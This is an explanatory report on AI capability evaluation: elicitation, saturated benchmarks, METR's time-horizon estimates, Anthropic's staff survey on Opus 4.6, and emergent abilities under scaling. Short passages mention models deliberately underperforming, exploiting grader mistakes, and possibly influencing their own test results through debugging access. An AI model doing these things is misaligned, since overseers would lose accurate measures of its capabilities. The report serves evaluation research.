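A failed test can still give a usable upper bound on a model's capability if the testers are at least as skilled and well equipped as the people who will later use the model, and if any training they do rewards the model for its full performance.

Redwood Research compares testers with users mostly by labour and skill. A developer worried about terrorists acting alone might hire 100 full-time contractors to try to misuse the model. The contractors would probably outnumber all such terrorists, and each would probably be more skilled. They could also read about better methods when outsiders publish them. The same team could not match everyone in the world who works on AI, so its results give an upper bound only for the threat that the developer chose.

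Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack. A developer can give testers a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, or let them fine-tune it. Barnett and Thiergart add that this advantage lasts only while nobody steals the model, since a thief could fine-tune it too. They doubt that testers can match a hostile state, whose best methods are likely to be secret.

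Under the training condition, testers fine-tune the model on tasks like the one that worries them and give it a lower reward whenever it performs below its best. With enough examples that closely resemble the test, this training should remove whatever was holding the model back. Redwood Research warns that good examples are expensive and that developers may be unable to afford enough of them. Developers may also be unable to train some abilities directly. For example, a model might learn to improve over a month of work by extending what it learned from tasks lasting days, but developers may be unable to train it on month-long tasks.

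Training a model to its full performance becomes harder once it surpasses the people who grade it. Graders can't reward the better of two answers if they can't tell which one it is, and the model may learn to exploit their mistakes. Expert demonstrations help only if the experts are at least as good at the task as the model, and even then the model's best approach may differ from theirs. In one set of AI research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts, and training them to imitate the experts might have made them worse. A capable model might also underperform on purpose, which training can correct only if the graders notice.

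Developers have some margin before this happens, because a person can spend a week assessing what a model did in five minutes. Computers can also grade tasks where success is easy to check, such as making a program run faster. The training condition should therefore hold for longer in software than in persuasion or long-range planning, which nobody can score reliably.

The comparison between testers and users also becomes less reliable as models improve. A skilled attacker has little reason to spend months improving a model that is worse than they are. Barnett and Thiergart expect the effort to become worthwhile once the model can do things the attacker cannot, so testers will face better-funded rivals. If the danger is that the model will act on its own, comparing groups of people is not enough, because the model may use abilities that none of them has found.

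### How much have testers missed?

Researchers disagree about how much undiscovered ability today's models have. Some think nobody has fully explored any recent model. In their view, the last models to be studied that thoroughly were from around 2018, when thousands of researchers began several years of work on BERT, a family of language models from Google. Now a better model replaces the leading one within a few months, and the tasks that people care about change almost as quickly, so a company has little reason to spend a year improving a model that its successor will soon beat.

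To show how little anyone can rule out, one of these researchers imagines a strong team that works on today's best models for four years, with a tenth of the computing power used to train them. The researcher sees no way to prove that the team couldn't get the models to automate 95% of current AI research tasks, though most people in the field would probably say it couldn't. A critic replies that trends and indirect evidence would give a fairly good idea of whether it could.

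Others think that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds, now brings out most of the abilities that are easy to reach. Developers spend far more on this than outside testers could spend on scaffolds. In this view, the gap has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, at least for the kinds of task models practise and for runs of similar length. To be cautious, testers could assume that a model would do as well on messier, hard-to-grade work as it does on the tasks it has practised. Much longer runs might reveal abilities that would otherwise appear 6 to 12 months later, but they would cost too much to be practical.

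The coding results support this second view. Models are trained heavily on coding, and in Liu and Han's tests changing the scaffold usually mattered little. Kim and colleagues also tested how far better scaffolds could improve a small model on research questions. Several of the 40 scaffolds from one of their searches brought it up to the level of a model four times its size on easy and medium questions, but none did on hard ones. A new model can evidently bring improvements that better scaffolds for the old one do not.

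In cybersecurity, longer runs raised the time horizon from 2 hours to 14, which is about 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier found that horizons on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months at the lower token limit, so the longer runs were equivalent to about 13 months of progress, slightly more than the top of the estimate. They were also practical. In AISI's tests with Irregular, a run of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A developer who relied on short runs could therefore have measured capabilities a year behind those an ordinary attacker could afford to use.

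The two sides also mean different things by the gap. If it covers only what a competent team could bring out in a few weeks with known methods, it is probably small for coding and larger for security work. If it includes everything that thousands of people might discover over several years, nobody has measured it. Researchers could start by applying today's best methods to the best model from 6, 12 or 18 months ago and seeing how close it comes to current models.

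### Guarantees and probabilities

Some critics go further and doubt that evaluations can work even in principle, because no test could show that a model will never do something, whatever methods people later invent to elicit it. To know that, researchers would need a scientific understanding of these systems that they don't have.

Defenders of evaluations concede that failing a test doesn't prove a model lacks a capability, but reply that developers need only a probability. Developers would estimate a range for what a model could do after a stated amount of further effort, and act if the upper end of that range crossed a capability threshold. For example, a developer that had spent $1 million and ten person-years on elicitation would predict what 10 or 100 times as much effort could achieve. It would also check its past predictions and widen its ranges if earlier ones had been too narrow.

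Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and 30% with 10 million, a gain of 5 points each time the tokens double. If the steady rise that AISI measured continues, the model will solve about 47% with 100 million tokens. After allowing for errors in past forecasts, the developer might be 95% sure that the figure will be below 60%. If the developer's threshold is 55%, it should add safeguards now, even though its best guess is below the threshold and the model's highest measured score is 30%.

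A range like this is reliable only if past improvements are a fair sample of future ones. Developers can learn fairly quickly how much longer runs or better prompts usually add, because they can repeat the measurement on every new model. New kinds of improvement are harder to allow for. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became publicly available only in late 2024, and the gains from earlier prompts and scaffolds would have given little idea of how much they would add. If elicitation gains follow no regular pattern, developers won't be able to calculate a useful range and will have good reason to treat a failed test with more caution.

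## What happens when a model outgrows the test?

Better elicitation can raise a model's score only while the test still contains tasks that the model fails. A benchmark is saturated when leading models solve nearly all of its tasks, so that their scores no longer separate them. A top score still shows that a model can do these tasks, but it doesn't show what else the model can do.

MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects from astronomy to international law, took about four years to saturate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4, and between 88% and 93% for every leading model since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%. Public tests of hacking skill haven't lasted as long. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports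 a claim by the security company Armadin that its AI agents beat all of them within four weeks.

### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 widely used text benchmarks and found that 29 showed high or very high saturation. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level anyone can expect. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are still low, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may pull ahead. Their index of saturation is

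S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the uncertainty in the difference between them. When the five scores are almost equal, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. The 29 benchmarks had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of them had an S of at least 0.9.

The count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Take a test of 400 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%. Their method treats it as a test of 20 questions and gives S = 0.96, or very high saturation. With all 400 questions, S is 0.44, which is moderate. When they tried the full numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking changed little. The index also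 doesn't separately measure how close scores are to the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It is safer to conclude that many popular benchmarks no longer separate the top five models well than that models have mastered half of them.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, and benchmarks with more questions were less so. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did that. More questions help testers tell two similar models apart, but they don't raise the highest level of ability a test can measure unless they are also harder. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation can be good news, since it may mean models have mastered a useful task. But a developer trying to rule out a dangerous ability can no longer get reassurance from a saturated test.

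### Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks

METR's test saturates differently because its result is a length of time, which has no maximum. As a model fails fewer of the tasks, the upper end of the estimate becomes very uncertain. This was already happening in December 2025, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR doubted that the model was as capable as the upper figure and attributed that figure to a shortage of long tasks.

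METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the larger suite that followed in January. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, although METR had human timings for only five of the 31. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Within a month, METR had tested Claude Opus 4.6, which solved over 80% of the tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, and Lee gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR therefore couldn't rule out that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a full working week.

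A horizon estimated from only a few long tasks is very uncertain. Suppose a model solves five out of ten 16-hour tasks, which suggests a horizon of 16 hours. A model with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81% on such tasks could plausibly get that result. If the success curve has a slope of 0.6, those rates correspond to horizons of about 3 hours and 87 hours.

Easier tasks help to raise the lower end. On the same curve, a model with a 3-hour horizon would solve 83% of half-hour tasks, one with a 12-hour horizon would solve 94%, and one with an 87-hour horizon would solve 99%. Opus 4.6 solved 94% of the tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of the suite. That is evidence against a 3-hour horizon, but it doesn't rule out an 87-hour one, because a few careless mistakes could account for the gap between 94%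 and 99%. Tasks of 64 hours would separate the two longer horizons much better, with success rates of 19% and 57%, but METR had none longer than 30 hours.

Careless mistakes on easy tasks can make a model look more capable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve of success rate against task length no longer had to be shallow to account for failures on easy tasks, so it dropped more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

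A few hard tasks can affect the estimate just as much. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. Before METR corrected an error in its method, the estimate was about 14.5 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or less could have moved that figure to something like 8 or 20 hours.

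METR staff replied to the critique that Opus 4.6's true horizon was too long for the suite to measure accurately. In November 2026, METR reported results on newer, harder tasks.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, its capability threshold for a model that could take over the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic had built tests on which a low enough score would rule this out, but its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them. In one test, the model used an experimental scaffold to make a piece of low-level code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours.

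"Saturated" has a looser meaning here, because the model had passed Anthropic's marks for ruling out the threshold but had not always come near the maximum score. On one suite of research tasks it scored 0.61, just above the mark of 0.6. It missed other marks. When asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code, it passed 66% of the complex checks, short of the 90% mark. It also fell short on the hardest forecasting task and on a set of 45 difficult bug fixes from a flawed benchmark. Anthropic still judged that the automated tests were no longer useful for ruling out AI R&D-4.

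The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked whether, within three months, better scaffolds and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

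METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question again, so the accurate count was 15 who thought it unlikely and one unclear. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, which covered both 1% and 49%, so even a unanimous result would have left a wide range of possible risk. METR also thought the wording could have nudged staff towards low answers, because the main question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose first answers implied a higher risk.

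Anthropic acknowledged that the case was weaker than for any earlier model. It called the situation a grey zone and published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, a step it had planned for models that cross the threshold. Publishing the report was sensible under uncertainty, but it did not make the survey better evidence.

### What a harder test costs

Testers could add longer tasks, but they would need people to do them first to find out how long they take. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, or about 20 people working full-time for a month. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, that is $160,000, and hiring specialists could easily push the total above $1 million. Failed attempts add to the cost because they don't supply a usable time. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks lasting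 several weeks, since they might have to leave their jobs.

Money can't remove all of the delay in building a harder test. METR found that time horizons, the length of tasks a model can complete with 50% success, doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023. At that rate, horizons grow about 2.6-fold in six months. If a suite took six months to build and its tasks were 2.6 times as long as the best model's horizon at the start, the best model at the end could already solve half of them.

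MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR, asks models to rebuild existing programs without seeing their code. Its builders can make it harder by choosing larger programs, but models could already do many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. In the results covered by The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and no model solved the hardest tasks. Those tasks are also expensive to run. One attempt at one of the largest cost $2,600, while the budget for many software benchmarks is only $1 to $10 per task.

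In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two of the group's benchmark builders are more optimistic. Greg Burnham suggests comparing benchmark costs with AI companies' revenue, next to which $1 million is small. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written in 2023, took about two years to saturate. Burnham also recommends trying a few sample tasks on current models before building the rest. His colleague Tom Adamczewski guesses that AI tools double the speed of his benchmark work.

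These are good reasons to expect new benchmarks to keep appearing. Burnham argues that any useful task a model still fails after half a day's elicitation can be made into a benchmark. That is enough for comparing models, but a safety decision needs a task where failure is evidence against a particular danger. Relying on AI to build tests faster is also risky. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it, and warned that a model with bad aims could use such access to influence its own results.

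### Work that a program can't grade

Longer tests also have to be gradable. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* explains that a program can grade the benchmark because a correct solution must match the original program's output exactly, including on tests that the model never sees. This precision also helps the model by giving it a clear target and letting it check its progress against the original, so it can stay on task for a very long time.

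Most long projects give no such help. Lee points out that real work often depends on other people, that its goals may change, and that colleagues can disagree about whether the result is good. A METR researcher who replied to the critique of METR's suite said that most tasks that take people more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. If testers keep only long tasks that a program can grade, they will measure an increasingly unusual kind of work.

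In the Anthropic survey, staff complained that Opus 4.6 missed simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and overlooked consequences of its changes that no test covered. They thought these weaknesses helped keep the model below the threshold. A program that checks only whether the code works would miss most of them. Experts can judge them, but they need time to read the work and may disagree.

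### Unsolved problems, uplift studies and expert panels

Testers can avoid both the ceiling and the cost of human timings by using problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI does this with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of mathematics research questions whose solutions a program can check. Burnham says the main difficulty is thinking of suitable questions, because few interesting open problems have answers that are easy to verify. Each problem also works only once, because a published solution may end up in the training data of later models. Testers should therefore run all the models they want to compare at the same time.

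Solving an open problem is impressive evidence of a model's ability, so open problems give a good lower bound on what it can do. They give a poor upper bound, because an entry-level researcher would probably fail to solve them too. A model could fail every problem and still be able to replace that researcher.

An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with and without AI help, which is closer to what a developer wants to know about misuse. But these studies are slow, and small differences in their design can hide the model's effect. In one of Anthropic's trials, biology experts wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18.

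| Model | Time allowed | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

All three averages were well above 1.8, the level below which Anthropic would have been concerned. But errors fell with each extra day, so the comparison can't show which model helped most.

Uplift studies also get harder to run as AI becomes more useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that its randomised trial with software developers had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to work without it. The trial therefore missed the work that AI probably helped with most, and probably understated the benefit.

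Asking experts takes much less time, so it is the easiest of these methods to fit in before a release. Anthropic had more than a dozen biology specialists probe Opus 4.6, and a US government centre examined it for a week. But expert judgement is also the easiest method to get wrong, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR had found in its earlier trials. In Anthropic's survey, staff estimated that the same model had raised their productivity by anything from 30% to 700%. A larger panel would reduce the effect of individual mistakes but not of shared ones.

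Outside reviewers can check a company's reasoning, but that also takes time. METR began its official review of Anthropic's risk report in March 2026 and published it in May, about three months after the release of Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but said that Anthropic's report had not established this. METR relied partly on its own test results and partly on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had those months of evidence when it decided to release the model.

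## Do new capabilities appear without warning as models grow?

Even a harder test can only measure a model that already exists. To predict what a larger model will do, developers can train several small ones, plot their scores and extend the curve. This works well for forecasting how accurately a model will predict text, which is what language models first learn to do. It works much less well for the downstream tasks people care about, such as answering exam questions or writing programs. On some of these tasks, small models score near zero and larger ones suddenly score well.

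### Smooth gains in predicting text

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 80% would have a loss of 0.22.

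A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's size, data or computing power to its performance. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which can be written as

Loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Researchers fit all five constants to the results of training runs. If a were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term.

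These laws have sometimes misled developers, even about loss. An influential 2020 study concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, so developers trained early language models on too little text. A 2022 study found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how each team counted parameters and tuned its smallest models.

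### The 2022 claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Loss had fallen smoothly as computing power grew more than ten-million-fold, but scores on dozens of tasks had not risen smoothly. On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

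Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. They didn't claim that each ability has a fixed threshold, and they expected better training data to let smaller models acquire some abilities. They also warned that scoring a long answer as either right or wrong could hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, the loss on the right answers was already falling while accuracy was still flat. They thought this scoring method was at best part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers.

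### The 2023 reply

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates the jump. Suppose a model gets each step of an answer right with probability p, and p rises smoothly as models grow. If the answer has n steps, the testers give credit only when all of them are right, and mistakes are independent, then the model's score is

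Accuracy = pⁿ

For an answer of 20 steps, this gives the following results.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

The middle column rises by less than four steps out of 20, while the last column rises from almost no success to success most of the time.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models sometimes got an answer completely right, which a short test can easily miss.

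They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples of emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under one of two scores. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. The second score addresses the point about multiple-choice tests, since a model gets no credit for ranking the right option a close second. By choosing a harsh enough score, they also produced sudden "abilities" in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

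The reply explains why the curve bends, but the jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a break-in that requires 20 steps fails if any step fails. In the table, a model that improves from 90% to 99% on each step goes from succeeding occasionally to succeeding dependably. A developer who tracked only whole answers would have had little warning of that change.

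A developer who tracked accuracy on single steps would have had more warning, but the forecast would need to be very accurate. If they predicted 97% accuracy per step and the true figure was 99%, they would expect 54% of 20-step answers to be entirely correct, when the actual share would be 82%. Mistakes are also not independent in practice, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge. A model that is right on 90% of steps might get every step right in nine answers out of ten and every step wrong in the tenth. It would then succeed 90% of the time, compared with 12% if mistakes were independent.

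### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Performance on multiple-choice questions looks easier to forecast because each answer is a single choice. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, used five model families and twelve benchmarks to find out where predictability is lost. A tester converts the model's output into a score as follows.

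1. Take the probability the model gives to the right option, out of everything it could write next.
2. Divide this by the total probability of all the options on offer, which gives the right option's share.
3. Mark the question correct if no other option has a larger share.

The probability in step 1 follows computing power closely. On a benchmark of science questions, its correlation with computing power was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After step 2, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and step 3 weakened the relationship further.

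The wrong options cause the loss. If the right option has 40% of the probability a model gives to four options, the model is correct when the other three have 20% each and wrong when one of them has all 60%. A larger model can therefore do worse even though it gives the right option a higher probability. For example, a small model that gives the right option a probability of 0.04 and the others 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 answers correctly, while a larger model that gives the right option 0.10 and the others 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02 answers incorrectly.

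Such shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because the result on each one depends on whether a particular wrong option becomes more probable than the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that larger models usually give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, which makes these probabilities partly predictable. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

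This also limits the advice that many readers took from the 2023 paper, which was to use gentler scores. One of these, the Brier score, gives partial credit based on the probabilities, and in 2023 it removed the jumps in LaMDA's results. In the later experiments, however, it was about as weakly related to computing power as the right option's share was. A gentler score can therefore smooth a curve without making it possible to predict how larger models will score.

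### How many tasks follow a law?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved along a smooth, predictable curve as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to fit, showed no trend, or jumped.

The choice of validation data, the text on which researchers measure a model's loss, could even reverse a result. The earlier study had trained models on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On a reading comprehension test, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on web text, but the C4 models seemed better when they measured it on computer code, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

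Trends also changed from one study to another. Scores on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which used a different number of answer options. A reading test showed no trend in the second study, apparently because its models were too similar in loss to reveal one. Some of the irregular tasks may therefore be predictable with better experiments. Lourie, Hu and Cho describe their result as a finding about current practice, and 39% is not an estimate of how many capabilities will ever be predictable.

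Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, give a more hopeful picture. They work at Apple and trained models with up to 17 billion parameters under controlled conditions. They skipped loss altogether and fitted a law that links computing power C directly to accuracy Q, which they adjusted so that guessing counts as zero:

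−ln Q = A / C^α

If α were 0.2, for instance, a model with an accuracy of 40% would reach 53% with 6.7 times as much computing power. Across twelve benchmarks, the forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times as much computing power as those in the fit were off by an average of 2 percentage points. The largest average error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

This is good evidence that developers can forecast how an existing ability will improve over a modest range. But Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. Their law therefore can't be used to predict when an ability will first appear, and in the 2022 examples scores had stayed near zero while computing power grew a hundredfold or more.

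More flexible methods may reduce the error further. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from the past scores of many publicly available models instead of assuming one formula. The network's mean error on 66 tasks was about 2 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

### Trends that cancel out before a jump

A flat score can also hide large changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions by how well the smaller models had done on them. As models grew, results on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again, while results on the hardest fell and then rose. Suppose three successive models score 60%, 70% and 60% on easy questions and 30%, 20% and 30% on hard ones. Each averages 45%. If the next model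 scores 70% and 40%, the average jumps to 55%.

In one hard question, models had to say where, under the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow from". Smaller models gave an average probability of 18% to the right answer and 29% to the answer that would be right without "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse than one that guesses. Wu and Lo suggest that results on hard questions start to rise once models stop making mistakes like this.

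Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It divides the questions into three groups by difficulty and fits one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, using only models below the jump. It then extends both curves, averages them, and converts the result into accuracy using the relationship that held among the smaller models. On MMLU, it predicted the rise, which an ordinary S-shaped curve missed. They also tried it on arithmetic and on questions in Persian. On arithmetic, the ordinary curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration.

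These tests were easier than a real forecast. Wu and Lo found the start of each jump by looking at the full curve, and they chose which curve shapes to fit after seeing how easy and hard questions behaved. A developer would not know that the latest model was just below a jump. A proper backtest would use only what was known at the time, run the method on many flat curves, and count how often it predicted a jump that never came. The method also covers only multiple-choice questions, and Wu and Lo doubt that every emergent ability follows this pattern. Still, a developer who sees a flat score should check the easy and hard questions separately.

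### Chance differences between training runs

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained small models hundreds of times on addition, changing only the random numbers that set up each run. They tested the models on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some runs doing well and the rest failing. Larger models landed in the successful cluster more often, so the average rose gradually even though the most common result jumped.

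When a developer trains only one model of each size, chance differences between training runs can produce almost any curve. Suppose a small model has a 30% chance of learning a skill and a larger one has a 70% chance. If the developer trains one of each, there is a 49% chance that only the larger model learns the skill, so that it seems to appear with size. There is a 21% chance that both models learn it, a 21% chance that neither does, and a 9% chance that only the small one does.

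Zhao and colleagues found the same two clusters when they used continuous scores, so harsh scoring cannot fully explain the jumps. Fully training a large language model repeatedly would cost too much, so they reset the last layers of an existing model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times. Some versions scored close to zero on MMLU because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least as well as guessing. All 80 versions of a model three times as large had learned the format.

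*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked ten training runs at each of five model sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Models of the two largest sizes learned to do this in every run, but some smaller models never did. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. At the same point, the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on. This jump occurred during training rather than between model sizes, but all-or-nothing scoring cannot have caused it because probability is a continuous measure.

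The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters and the tasks were simple, so the results don't show how often frontier models gain important skills this way. But they are a reason to be cautious about tests run partway through training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, warns that if an ability can appear after a little more training, such tests offer limited assurance about the finished model.

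### Small experiments as guides to large models

In 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues found that scaling laws for loss hold for models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one chip. Researchers had come to regard small models as unreliable guides to large ones. Small models are, however, very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. No law was visible when the experiments tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. The law was clear but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate only with 256.

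Such a search is feasible because training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million each. The scaling laws also predicted the loss of models about eight times larger than any used to fit them. In extrapolations to much larger models, small errors grew, and laws fitted to different samples of runs gave different predictions of the final loss.

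Loss can help a developer choose between two designs, because models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they reach the same loss. But the developer can't tell from the loss what those abilities will be. The relationship between loss and abilities also no longer holds when the training data changes, as it usually does from one generation of models to the next.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information from small models that score near zero on the test itself. They gave the models hints, for example by showing them part of a worked solution, and measured how accuracy rose with the size of the hint. More help had much the same effect as a larger model. Suppose a small model gets 25% of problems right when it sees 60% of each solution, and ten times as much computing power is worth another 20% of the solution.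 A model with 1,000 times as much computing power should then get 25% right with no hint at all.

They tested this on Delphi, a set of models built for scaling experiments, using school mathematics problems. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, they forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models missed by 13 points. Across five model families and three benchmarks, the hinted forecasts had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary law. In the most extreme case, the ordinary law predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

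This is the best evidence so far that developers can sometimes predict a jump. But the Delphi forecast relied on hints from a more capable model, and developers at the frontier may not have one. That model could see the solutions and influenced the small model's choice of each token. When van Adrichem and colleagues had to use a helper model from the same family as the models they were testing, the forecasts were poor. Simpler hints that only reveal part of the solution don't need a helper model.

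Chance also affected the Delphi forecasts. Their average error was 3.3 points with several training runs at most model sizes, but 10.2 points with only the original runs, mostly one per size. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem. It could be extended to long computer tasks by starting a model partway through a successful attempt, but van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried this. They also did not test dangerous capabilities. Fine-tuning small models on a task is another way to look for an ability before it appears.

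### A larger model or a new training method?

The laws so far describe what happens when developers make the same kind of model larger. Scores can also jump because of a new method, and it is easy to mistake one cause for the other. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with a broadly similar design and about eight times as much computing power, so a larger model was enough.

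A capability can also appear in a smaller model than earlier results would suggest. GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10²³ operations of training before it could add four- or five-digit numbers when it answered directly. Researchers then fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out their intermediate steps, which began to help with eight-digit addition in a model trained with about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 3,500 times fewer, though the ratio is rough because the models came from different families. A scaling law fitted to models that answer directly would have predicted that eight-digit addition required far more training than the LaMDA model had.

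Some methods help only above a certain model size, so small experiments can miss their value. Wei and colleagues report that asking LaMDA to reason step by step helped only at around 100 billion parameters. Training LaMDA models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved much larger ones. A developer who tried either method on small LaMDA models would have had good reason to drop it. Soon afterwards, however, another team improved smaller models of a different design by training them to follow instructions.

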